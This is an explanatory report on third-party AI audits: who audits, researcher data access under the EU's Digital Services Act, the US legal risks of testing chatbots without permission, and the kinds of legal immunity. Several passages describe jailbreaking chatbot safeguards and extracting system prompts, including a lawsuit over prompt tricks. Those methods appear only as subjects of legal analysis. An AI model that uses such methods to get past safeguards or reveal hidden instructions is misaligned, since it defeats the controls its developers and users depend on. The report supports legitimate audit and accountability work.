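# Legal protections, access rights and accountability for third-party AI auditors

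## What third-party AI audits are and why auditors might need special powers

In a third-party AI audit, someone independent of the company that develops or uses an AI system assesses the system or the company against stated expectations. Regulators, academics, journalists, law firms, advocacy groups and consultancies all do this work, on products ranging from hiring software to facial recognition. Some of their findings have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products. Yet many of these outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A company that objects to the testing can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

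Since 2021, researchers have proposed giving third-party AI auditors "auditor privileges", chiefly access to systems and records and protection from legal retaliation. The proposals usually impose duties in return, such as meeting professional standards and guarding the company's data. Much of the dispute is about who should qualify and how much protection they should get.

### Audits, evaluations and investigations

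Much of the vocabulary comes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison of how a product behaves with how someone has said it should. They classify audits, as is usual, by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as an internal AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to the contract; a city buying facial recognition software might ask for one. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party does the audit, typically using existing standards. Their examples of third-party auditors are Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry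 into Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when it examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

Outsiders hired by the audited company are hard to classify under this scheme. *Change from the Outside*, a chapter by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini written for the advocacy organization Algorithmic Justice League, classes anyone under contract to the audited company as a second-party auditor and reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual tie. By that definition, the Myanmar assessment was a second-party audit. The chapter also counts investigative journalists as third-party auditors, whereas *Outsider Oversight* notes that such work is "not conventionally considered" auditing. Depending on the definition used, a law protecting "third-party auditors" could cover a consultancy that the company pays but not the reporter who found the fault, or the reverse.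 The broad usage, which includes any outsider with a claim to independence, covers both and leaves a hired auditor's actual independence as a question of fact.

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. An evaluation measures what a system does, and the developer may run it without any pass mark. "Audit" usually implies some independence, though the techniques can be nearly identical. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to draw out harmful outputs or expose weaknesses. Bogen points out that red-teaming itself covers different tasks. A search for unforeseen harms calls for a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own approach, while a test of one safeguard may call for specialists and a fixed protocol.

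Investigative researchers often start with a suspicion and have to choose their own standard for testing it. ProPublica journalists, for example, examined a score that courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants. The journalists chose that measure of fairness themselves, and the vendor disputed it. An auditor working to an agreed standard would have avoided that dispute, but no such standard existed.

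Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, writing on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes between generating facts and analyzing evidence. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities generates facts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was analyzing evidence when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. A tester needs access to the system itself, while a reviewer needs internal documents and some way of knowing whether they are complete.

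### Three kinds of outsider

A contracted auditor is an outsider whom the audited company hires and gives access. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside the company and reviewed the documentation of a single assessment, but did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue then required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Because the company invites them in, contracted auditors have little reason to fear a lawsuit merely for investigating, but they do not control which questions the audit covers or what becomes public.

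Contracts can give auditors more freedom. Pymetrics, another vendor of hiring software, let outside academics examine its code and publish their full method and results. But other researchers objected to the "third-party" label in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

A vetted researcher is an outsider whom a regulator or accrediting body has approved for access that the public does not have. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, contains a detailed version of this role. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and, if it approves, asks a very large platform or search engine for the data on the researcher's behalf. The guidance page of the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions:

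- affiliation with a research organization;
- independence from commercial interests;
- disclosure of the project's funding;
- adequate security, data protection and confidentiality;
- a request that is necessary for the research and proportionate to it;
- a purpose connected with systemic risk in the EU;
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

Vetted researchers have a legal route to data but have not yet obtained any through it. One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator told the team that its application had failed five of the seven conditions. Two members had earlier taken part in a pilot on how to carry out the procedure, according to the team's account in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained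 data, as Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Bruns's notes on a conference keynote that September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), still recorded no approvals. A first round of applications under a new procedure is weak evidence of what the route will eventually yield, and the Commission official whom Brandstätter quoted thought the process was improving.

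The same process will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the added duties by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

Uninvited researchers are academics, journalists or advocates who test a public product without the company's permission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial face-analysis products that found unequal accuracy by gender and skin type. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring such differences. When it measured them in 2019, across 189 algorithms from 99 developers, it found that most performed much worse on people of color. *Change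 from the Outside* credits the outside audits with leading IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to police. Two of the chapter's authors, Raji and Buolamwini, worked on those audits, so they have an interest in that claim. The sequence at NIST is firmer evidence of the value of outside audits, because outsiders with no special access tested for differences that an official tester had not measured.

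Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and publish what they find. They cannot see training data, internal tests or complaint records. Their methods may also break a product's terms of service, which in the United States has raised fears of prosecution under anti-hacking law.

### What a government inspector has

Nursing home inspections offer a useful comparison for AI audits. To take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programs, a home must undergo an annual inspection by a state agency. Inspectors visit the premises, read clinical records and conduct interviews, and they come more often if the home performs poorly or someone complains. A home that shuts them out risks losing its public funding, so inspectors can demand records rather than only request them.

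American law also generally shields inspectors, as public employees, from personal liability for acts within their duties, though the extent varies by state and type of claim. Inspectors have a duty to report, and their findings go to the authorities and the public, so neither they nor the home can hide a bad result.

A contracted auditor has access only with the client's consent, and the client can often decide who reads the report. An approved vetted researcher could get data through the regulator's power to demand it and would have to publish the findings, but only for research into systemic risks at the largest services. An uninvited researcher has no power to demand data and no official status to cite as a defence if the company sues. Extending an inspector's immunity to all three would therefore do little for the contracted auditor, whose main difficulty is the contract, and would not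 itself give the other two any data.

### Raji's plan and its later versions

In October 2021, ahead of a Stanford conference on policy and AI, Raji set out a plan to close these gaps. Stanford HAI's account, *Radical Proposal* (2021), describes three linked parts. A national incident reporting system would collect complaints about harmful AI systems and show which systems most needed an audit. An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Certified auditors would then receive company data through a regulator with the legal power to demand it. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, because it already had investigative powers that it could share with qualified auditors.

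In this design, the regulator can compel companies to cooperate, which private auditors cannot do, and certification gives the regulator a reason to trust auditors with the data. Raji conceded that the field had no professional codes of conduct and no standard for a thorough audit, so the board did not yet have criteria for certifying auditors. Raji still wanted quick action, arguing that AI systems were already harming people.

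*Change from the Outside* expanded the plan to seven measures. The chapter appeared in a book published in March 2023, but it cites the DSA by its draft article numbers. Besides protected access, accreditation and incident tracking, it called for product standards, public notice of where AI is in use, attention to harms other than bias, and mechanisms to make companies act on audit findings. It was also more specific about the law, recommending that computer fraud and cybersecurity statutes include exceptions for journalists and academic researchers, and that vetted auditors receive data and documentation before and after a product's release.

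Those two requests differ on who deserves protection, since the exception depends on a person's occupation and the access depends on vetting. An advocacy group that tests a product without accreditation would get neither, even though the chapter includes such groups among the third-party auditors its proposals are meant to help.

*Outsider Oversight* put the proposal into a general framework. Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho broke the design of any audit system into five features:

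- target identification and scope: how someone picks the subject of an audit and fixes the criteria;
- independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate;
- auditor privileges: permissions and protections, with access and legal immunity as the examples;
- professionalization: rules on methods, conduct and qualifications;
- post-audit actions: what the auditor, the company or others must do with the results, including disclosure.

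They then compared 13 existing audit schemes, nearly all American. Ten were third-party schemes, and six of those show the range.

| Scheme | Who selects and pays the auditor | What the auditor can examine | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Regulator | Premises, clinical records, surveys, interviews | None listed |
| Clinical trials | Regulator | Premises, patient records | None listed |
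| Company financial statements | Audited company | Premises, financial statements, governance frameworks | Yes |
| California greenhouse gas reports | Audited company | Premises, emissions and product data, interviews | Yes |
| Children's products | Audited company | Laboratory tests | Yes |
| Telecommunications equipment already on sale | Audited company | Laboratory tests | Yes |

Raji, Xu and colleagues found that every audit system in the survey gives auditors some access to otherwise confidential information, and they called the lack of access the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They rejected trade secrecy as an excuse for denying access, since other industries have secrets too and a company need not hand everything over. NIST, for instance, tests facial recognition through a custom interface while the companies keep their models. They found that wherever the audited company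 picks and pays a third-party auditor, some body accredits the auditor. They warned that if the company chooses the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterward, the audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit.

The finding on access is sound for hospitals, accounts and emissions. It is weaker for toys and telecommunications equipment, where the only access listed is laboratory testing, since anyone who buys a toy can test it. The choice of cases also favors the finding, because official and contractual schemes come with an invitation or a legal mandate. The 13 cases leave out the public crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which the paper praises elsewhere. The institute is a private body that does much of its work by buying cars and crashing them. The success of its ratings suggests that some valuable auditing needs only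 the freedom to test a product and publish the result.

Raji, Xu and colleagues include immunity in their definition of auditor privileges, but their survey of other industries records only access, so it cannot show whether auditors in those industries have immunity or do better work because of it. They suggest only that professional standards could define limited conditions under which an auditor would be liable, and that an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or neglected data security could lose accreditation.

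### Who audits AI and what they lack

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues including Raji and Buolamwini, catalogued 438 individuals at 189 organizations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. The team interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party; some chose more than one label and others chose none. Most respondents were in the United States, Britain or the EU.

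Auditors named companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their biggest barriers. Several interviewees said companies were reluctant because lawyers feared that looking for discrimination would create evidence of it. Among the 43 auditors who answered a question on unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix what they found, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before a system's release. Others lacked reports of harm after release (42%), the system's outputs or decisions (40%), the ability to publish (37%) or the system's technical inputs (35%). Four in five auditors had recommended changes that never happened. Ojewale, Vecchione, Raji and colleagues (2024) later sorted AI audits by who conducts them and likewise found that only some lead to the accountability their authors want.

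No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap between insiders and outsiders is wide. The second-party result also suggests that a contract alone does not get an auditor the necessary material.

The evidence on auditors' need for legal protection comes from the interviews. None of the ten needs in the published survey results concerns it, so the survey doesn't show how many auditors want it. One interviewee, a journalist who scrapes websites for data, called the law probably the biggest barrier and said the threat of prosecution "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do."

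Respondents favored mandatory audits (95%) and mandatory disclosure of at least some results (82%), but they ranked accreditation among the bottom three of 13 regulatory priorities. That is awkward for Raji's plan to give companies' data only to certified auditors, because the respondents are the people who would have to seek certification.

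## The legal risks of testing an AI system without permission

The journalist who told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about the threat of prosecution was worried about scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. Companies may also object to other methods. Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to test, without permission, how easily a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The researcher opens several accounts under invented names, writes prompts to get past the chatbot's safeguards, runs a script that saves thousands of answers, and publishes the results. Each step before publication may breach a contract, and some may violate a statute. Since 2020, American courts have removed much of the risk of prosecution, but companies can still sue for breach of contract and close accounts.

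### Opening the accounts

Anyone who signs up for a chatbot accepts its terms of service, a contract with the company that usually incorporates a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Many websites also forbid false names and fake accounts, so a researcher who uses one may breach the terms just by signing up.

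The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, could make the consequences much worse. It makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access, and it covers every computer connected to the internet. Violations can carry up to 10 years in prison, and anyone who suffers "damage" or "loss" from one can sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorized, giving a false name on a sign-up form could be a federal crime.

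In 2016, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, joined a lawsuit challenging that reading. They planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race or gender. The profiles would state that they were fake, but posting them would still break the sites' rules.

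The case ended on March 27, 2020, when Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the plan was not a crime. Bates held that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Someone who logs in with the password of a fake account they created has not bypassed one. Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor notice of what is criminal. He also reasoned that enforcing them through criminal law would let every website operator define its own crimes.

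The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used a valid login to look up a license plate in exchange for money, which department policy forbade. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, but the Court reversed the conviction in a majority opinion by Justice Barrett. Under the opinion's "gates-up-or-down" test, people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. Barrett added that the law's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A company would therefore struggle to use the CFAA to recover money it lost through bad publicity.

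Both decisions left questions open. In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. A commentator on Lawfare found this puzzling, since the case itself was about a policy. In the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, Paul Ohm, a law professor who uses and teaches such research methods, expected lower courts to reject liability based on terms of service. But he thought it unsettled whether a company could make further visits to a public website illegal by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Bates had also left that question open, and had noted that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law.

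Researchers face more legal risk if they continue testing after a warning or a ban. In a 2016 case brought by Facebook, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, said that people can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by accessing a computer without permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked it. Opening a new account after a ban is therefore riskier than opening the first one.

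Decisions about public web pages may not help much with chatbots either. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a data analytics company, the Ninth Circuit indicated that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view. Longpre and colleagues point out that leading AI models generally require an account and that their answers are not public. hiQ's success under the CFAA also did not protect it from a contract claim. In 2022 a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

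### Getting past the safeguards

Usage policies generally forbid jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer tried to block. It is less clear whether a jailbreak is also hacking, because it goes through the same text box as any other prompt, and a model's refusal to answer is not a check on the user's identity. A researcher's position is weaker if the prompt extracts something that was off limits to all users, such as another customer's data or the system prompt (the hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's behavior).

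In 2024, OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking because the newspaper had tested whether OpenAI's model would reproduce articles. OpenAI made the accusation while trying to get parts of the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025. In one complaint, it accused a competitor of using prompts to trick the chatbot into revealing its system prompt. According to an analysis on JD Supra, OpenEvidence alleged theft of trade secrets, breach of contract, unfair competition, and violations of the CFAA and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

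None of the three suits ended in a verdict. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway Medical after Doximity, another defendant, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled with Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity, which had sued each other, also settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). A developer could still bring the same claims against an academic.

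The trade secret claim would depend on how the researcher got the information. Federal law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but only against people who acquire, use or disclose it wrongfully. Reverse engineering is not wrongful in itself, but misrepresentation is, so the company would have an argument against a researcher who used invented names.

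Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures. Security researchers sought an official exemption because the section hindered their work, and others have petitioned for one covering research on AI bias.

In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that crawling a website in defiance of its robots.txt file does not violate the DMCA's rule against circumvention, according to Sookman. The ruling favored OpenAI, which was defending its own crawling. A robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid but does not block access to them. The ruling suggests that a usage policy's ban on jailbreaking is not a technological barrier either, though a filter that blocks answers might be.

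Some tests carry a criminal risk that the company cannot remove. In some jurisdictions, knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content, especially images and video, can be illegal even as part of a safety test.

### Collecting the answers

Terms of service often prohibit scraping, so using the script may be another breach of contract. The script could also strengthen a CFAA claim if it slowed or disrupted the service, because "damage" under the statute includes making a system less available. A few thousand questions are unlikely to slow or disrupt a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

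Privacy law protects anyone whose personal information a model reveals, including people who aren't the company's customers. A model may repeat such information from its training data, and a researcher who stores or publishes it could face a claim from the person it describes or, in Europe, action by a data protection regulator. Longpre and colleagues would require researchers who find confidential data to stop testing, report the leak at once and delete their copies. These steps reduce the harm, but a researcher who deletes everything may find it harder to prove that the leak happened.

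### Publishing the findings

A company that sues a researcher for defamation must show that the researcher published a false statement of fact. If the company is a public figure, it must also show that the researcher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Accurate findings are therefore fairly safe from a defamation claim. A company that cannot meet those standards may instead sue over how the researcher collected the data.

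In July 2023, X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content online, and other defendants. CCDH had used a scraping tool to collect posts from ten accounts that X had banned and later reinstated, and had reported that the accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X alleged that, for other publications, CCDH had borrowed another organization's login to Brandwatch, a service that analyzes social media data. X sued for breach of contract over the scraping, and brought a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and two claims of interference with its contracts over the Brandwatch data. The company said advertisers had paused their spending because of CCDH's reports, costing it "at least tens of millions of dollars", but it did not sue for defamation.

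On March 25, 2024, the trial judge dismissed all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, describing the case as "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Breyer, 2024). X's lawyers had conceded that there would have been no damages if CCDH had scraped the site and published nothing. Breyer also held that contract damages must be foreseeable when the parties make the contract. When CCDH joined Twitter (now X) in 2019, years before Elon Musk bought the company and restored banned accounts, it could not have foreseen that scraping would lead to losses of this kind.

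Breyer also drew on earlier rulings that stop companies from using other claims to avoid the strict requirements of defamation law. In one, journalists went undercover to investigate how the Food Lion supermarket chain handled food. The appeals court refused to let the chain recover sales it lost because of their broadcast.

The decision protects researchers less than its language suggests. Breyer did not rule on whether CCDH had broken the scraping ban, or on CCDH's argument that public policy makes such a ban unenforceable. His reasoning about foreseeability also depends on when CCDH opened its account. A researcher who signs up today to expose a chatbot's faults could more easily foresee that the company would lose business.

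X has appealed, arguing that it sued over unlawful access and scraping rather than the report, and that CCDH was engaged in activism rather than newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on September 30, 2026, one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports CCDH, lists the decision as pending on its case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. CCDH won in the trial court within eight months but was still defending the case three years after X filed it.

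### Account closures and other retaliation

A company can close an account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They do describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder to open new accounts.

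A banned researcher's legal remedies are uncertain. In autumn 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's contract claim over its canceled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The court held that Facebook's owner, Meta, had acted as a publisher, so Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded it from the claim. A chatbot company might have more trouble with that defense because it supplies its own model's answers rather than other people's posts.

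In October 2020, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. It disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, saying it was protecting users' privacy in line with an order from the FTC. An FTC official publicly rejected that explanation, saying that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

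That summer AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, ended a study of Instagram that relied on data from about 1,500 volunteers. It said Facebook, Instagram's owner, had threatened "more formal engagement" if the project continued. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

Companies have also subpoenaed critics in lawsuits to which the critics were not parties. In 2021 the facial recognition company Clearview AI, then fighting privacy suits in Illinois, subpoenaed researchers and activists who had helped expose its business. The subpoenas covered their communications with journalists, and Clearview withdrew its demands after press coverage. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including Encode and The Midas Project, while defending a suit by Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was behind its critics. Those subpoenas concerned advocacy rather than testing, but an auditor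 who publishes criticism could receive one too.

Governments can also act against researchers. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pressuring American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, who was living in the United States. Ahmed sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. Even a binding promise from X not to sue would not have protected Ahmed from the government's actions.

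### Why companies restrict testing

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A criminal and a safety researcher can send a chatbot the same prompt, and the company may be unable to tell them apart. Someone who uses many accounts to save answers in bulk may be auditing the model, or may be a competitor trying to copy it. Longpre and colleagues, who want companies to protect researchers, acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish legitimate research from misuse without notable costs to developers.

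Testing can also threaten privacy and burden a company's systems, but how much depends on the project. A script that harvests strangers' profiles poses a greater privacy risk than the NYU extension, which collected ads that volunteers chose to share. Wilson and Mislove designed their hiring study to have at most a trivial effect on the websites. Bates found that evidence sufficient for the case to proceed, but also said the court was poorly placed to predict what security risks such research might create. Rules that limit harmful methods would address these concerns better than a ban on testing, though the company would still have to check who was following them.

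### How much research the threat deters

There is much better evidence that AI developers suspend researchers' accounts than that they sue researchers. X's contract suit against CCDH shows that a technology company will sue a nonprofit over research, but X sued as a social media company. OpenEvidence brought its claims over prompts against business rivals. For an academic who tests a chatbot, CFAA, DMCA and trade secret claims remain largely hypothetical. A researcher may still give up a project over a claim that would probably fail, because defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive.

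The most useful figures come from research on social media. In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. A majority feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. Respondents and interviewees described more than 100 studies of X that researchers had canceled, suspended or changed. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, so the survey cannot show how many of those studies would have been affected by the fear of a lawsuit alone. The coalition also campaigns for researchers' access, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

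For generative AI, Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and gave no sample size. They reported that some researchers delayed work, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder tests over more dangerous ones. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone whom legal uncertainty had kept from doing the research at all. That omission could make the problem look smaller than it is. But their paper also cites many published jailbreaks and other attacks on commercial models, and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so the terms do not stop all such work.

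In *Sandvig*, the government pointed to statements by Wilson and Mislove that they did not fear prosecution and had already done similar research, but Mislove also testified that the risk of exposing students to criminal charges weighed heavily on him. The threat of prosecution may therefore deter researchers unevenly. An established professor might accept the risk personally but be reluctant to assign the same work to a student.

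## Immunity, safe harbor, defense and indemnity compared

People who want to protect AI auditors often use "immunity" and "safe harbor" loosely, for legal protections that work differently. An immunity can end a lawsuit before the defendant has to justify anything. A defense may help only at trial, and an indemnity covers the defendant's costs without stopping the suit. The difference matters most to researchers who would win at trial but cannot afford to litigate that far.

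### Types of protection

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the basic distinction in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), a case about a private immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees sued GEO, which ran the center for the federal government, over rules that made them clean common areas without pay and offered $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that it was following its government contract. When the trial judge disagreed, GEO tried to appeal before trial.

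Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that GEO could not appeal immediately. A defendant who raises a defense argues that the conduct was lawful, and the court proceedings exist to settle that question. A defendant with immunity has a right not to stand trial, even if the conduct was unlawful. Nobody can restore that right after a trial, so a defendant in federal court can usually appeal immediately if the judge denies immunity. GEO had only a defense, so the detainees' suit, which began in 2014, could go ahead.

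Absolute immunity bars a claim for damages however badly the defendant behaved, as long as the act was part of the protected role. Judges have it for their rulings and witnesses for their testimony. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied it to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter without a hearing.

Qualified immunity is weaker. It protects officials from claims that they violated someone's constitutional or other federal rights, unless the law was already clear when they acted.

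Legislatures also grant good-faith immunity to people who do something useful that might get them sued. Every American state grants it to people who report suspected child abuse. Some of these statutes presume good faith, so the plaintiff has to disprove it. With an affirmative defense, such as fair use in copyright law, the defendant has to prove the facts that defeat the claim.

A legal safe harbor sets out conditions in advance and protects anyone who meets them. A legislature can create one by statute, or a company can do so by promising not to sue. The company's promise may also weaken a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), since access the company has permitted is not unauthorized. But the promise does not bind users, other companies or prosecutors.

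A researcher's protection also depends on who decides whether they have met the conditions. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's and Anthropic's security research policies gave the companies "final and sole discretion" over whether someone was acting in good faith, so a researcher relying on such a policy has to trust the company they are criticizing to judge them fairly.

Prosecutors can announce that they will not bring certain charges. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The department can change this policy, and companies can still sue researchers.

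| Protection | Who grants it | What it stops | When it works | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute immunity | Courts or a legislature | Damages claims over acts within the protected role | At the outset, usually with an immediate appeal | The defendant shows that the act was within the role |
| Qualified immunity | Courts | Damages claims for violating federal rights | Before trial, often with an immediate appeal | The defendant shows that the role qualifies; in many courts the plaintiff must then show that the law was clear |
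| Statutory good-faith immunity | Legislature | Claims the statute covers | Depends on the wording; often after both sides have gathered evidence | Varies; some statutes presume good faith |
| Affirmative defense | Legislature or courts | The particular claim it answers | Usually after evidence-gathering or at trial | The defendant proves it |
| Safe harbor in a statute | Legislature | Claims or penalties the statute covers | Depends on the wording | Usually the person relying on it proves that the conditions were met |
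| Promise not to sue | The company | The company's own claims | Before any suit if the company keeps its word, otherwise as a defense | The researcher shows that the promise covered the conduct |
| Indemnity | An employer, client, funder or insurer | Nothing; it pays costs or damages | As bills arrive, or after a judgment | The person seeking payment shows that the promise covers the loss |
| Non-enforcement policy | Prosecutor | Nothing in law; it makes charges less likely | Before charges | Usually nobody, because courts do not enforce it |

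None of these protections would keep a researcher's account open. Even someone with absolute immunity from lawsuits would still need a technical safe harbor, which is a separate commitment not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing.

### Private people doing public work

Government inspectors already have some official immunity, so one proposal is to give private auditors the same protection. American courts have granted immunity to some private people doing government work and refused it to others.

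The Supreme Court case *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) concerned Steve Filarsky, a private lawyer whom the city of Rialto, California, had hired to investigate a firefighter, Nicholas Delia. The city suspected Delia of doing building work at home while on sick leave. Filarsky ordered Delia to bring rolls of insulation out of the house for inspection. Delia sued Filarsky and the city officials, saying the order violated the Constitution. An appeals court gave the officials qualified immunity but refused it to Filarsky, who was not a city employee.

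The Supreme Court reversed. In 1871, when Congress passed the civil rights law Delia sued under, private citizens did much of the government's work, and judges gave them the same protection as full-time officials. The Court also thought the usual reasons for immunity applied to Filarsky. Fear of lawsuits can make people timid in public work, distract them from it or deter them from taking it. Without immunity, an outside expert could be "left holding the bag" while the officials involved were immune.

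The Court had reached the opposite result, by five votes to four, in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997). A Tennessee prisoner said two guards had injured him with overly tight restraints. The guards worked for a private company that managed the prison, and the majority refused them qualified immunity. It reasoned that competition would discourage guards from being too timid, because their employer could otherwise lose its contract to a rival. State law also required the company to carry insurance for victims, which made the guards less likely to have to pay damages themselves.

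In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia called the talk of market pressure "fanciful". He wrote that public officials choose the contractor and will mostly look at price. Lawsuits raise a company's costs even when it wins or has insurance, so its guards have a reason to be cautious.

An AI auditor whom a regulator hires for a single investigation and supervises closely would closely resemble Filarsky. A large, for-profit, insured audit firm would be more like the prison company. But the majority's argument about competition fits AI audits poorly. A state wants an orderly prison and can replace a contractor who fails to run one, whereas a company that pays for its own audit may prefer a timid auditor.

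Neither case would help much against the lawsuits auditors fear. Both concerned people who allegedly used government power to violate someone's constitutional rights. An AI company would be more likely to sue an auditor for breach of contract, trade secret theft or CFAA violations, and qualified immunity does not stop those claims.

Neither decision covers a researcher who has no government role. In the earlier case *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), the Court refused qualified immunity to private people who had used a state procedure to seize disputed property for their own ends. An uninvited researcher may have better motives, but also holds no office and does no work for the government.

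Under *GEO Group*, a private auditor working on a government contract cannot claim the government's immunity. The auditor would have a defense for anything the government had lawfully authorized and directed, but might have to go to trial to establish it.

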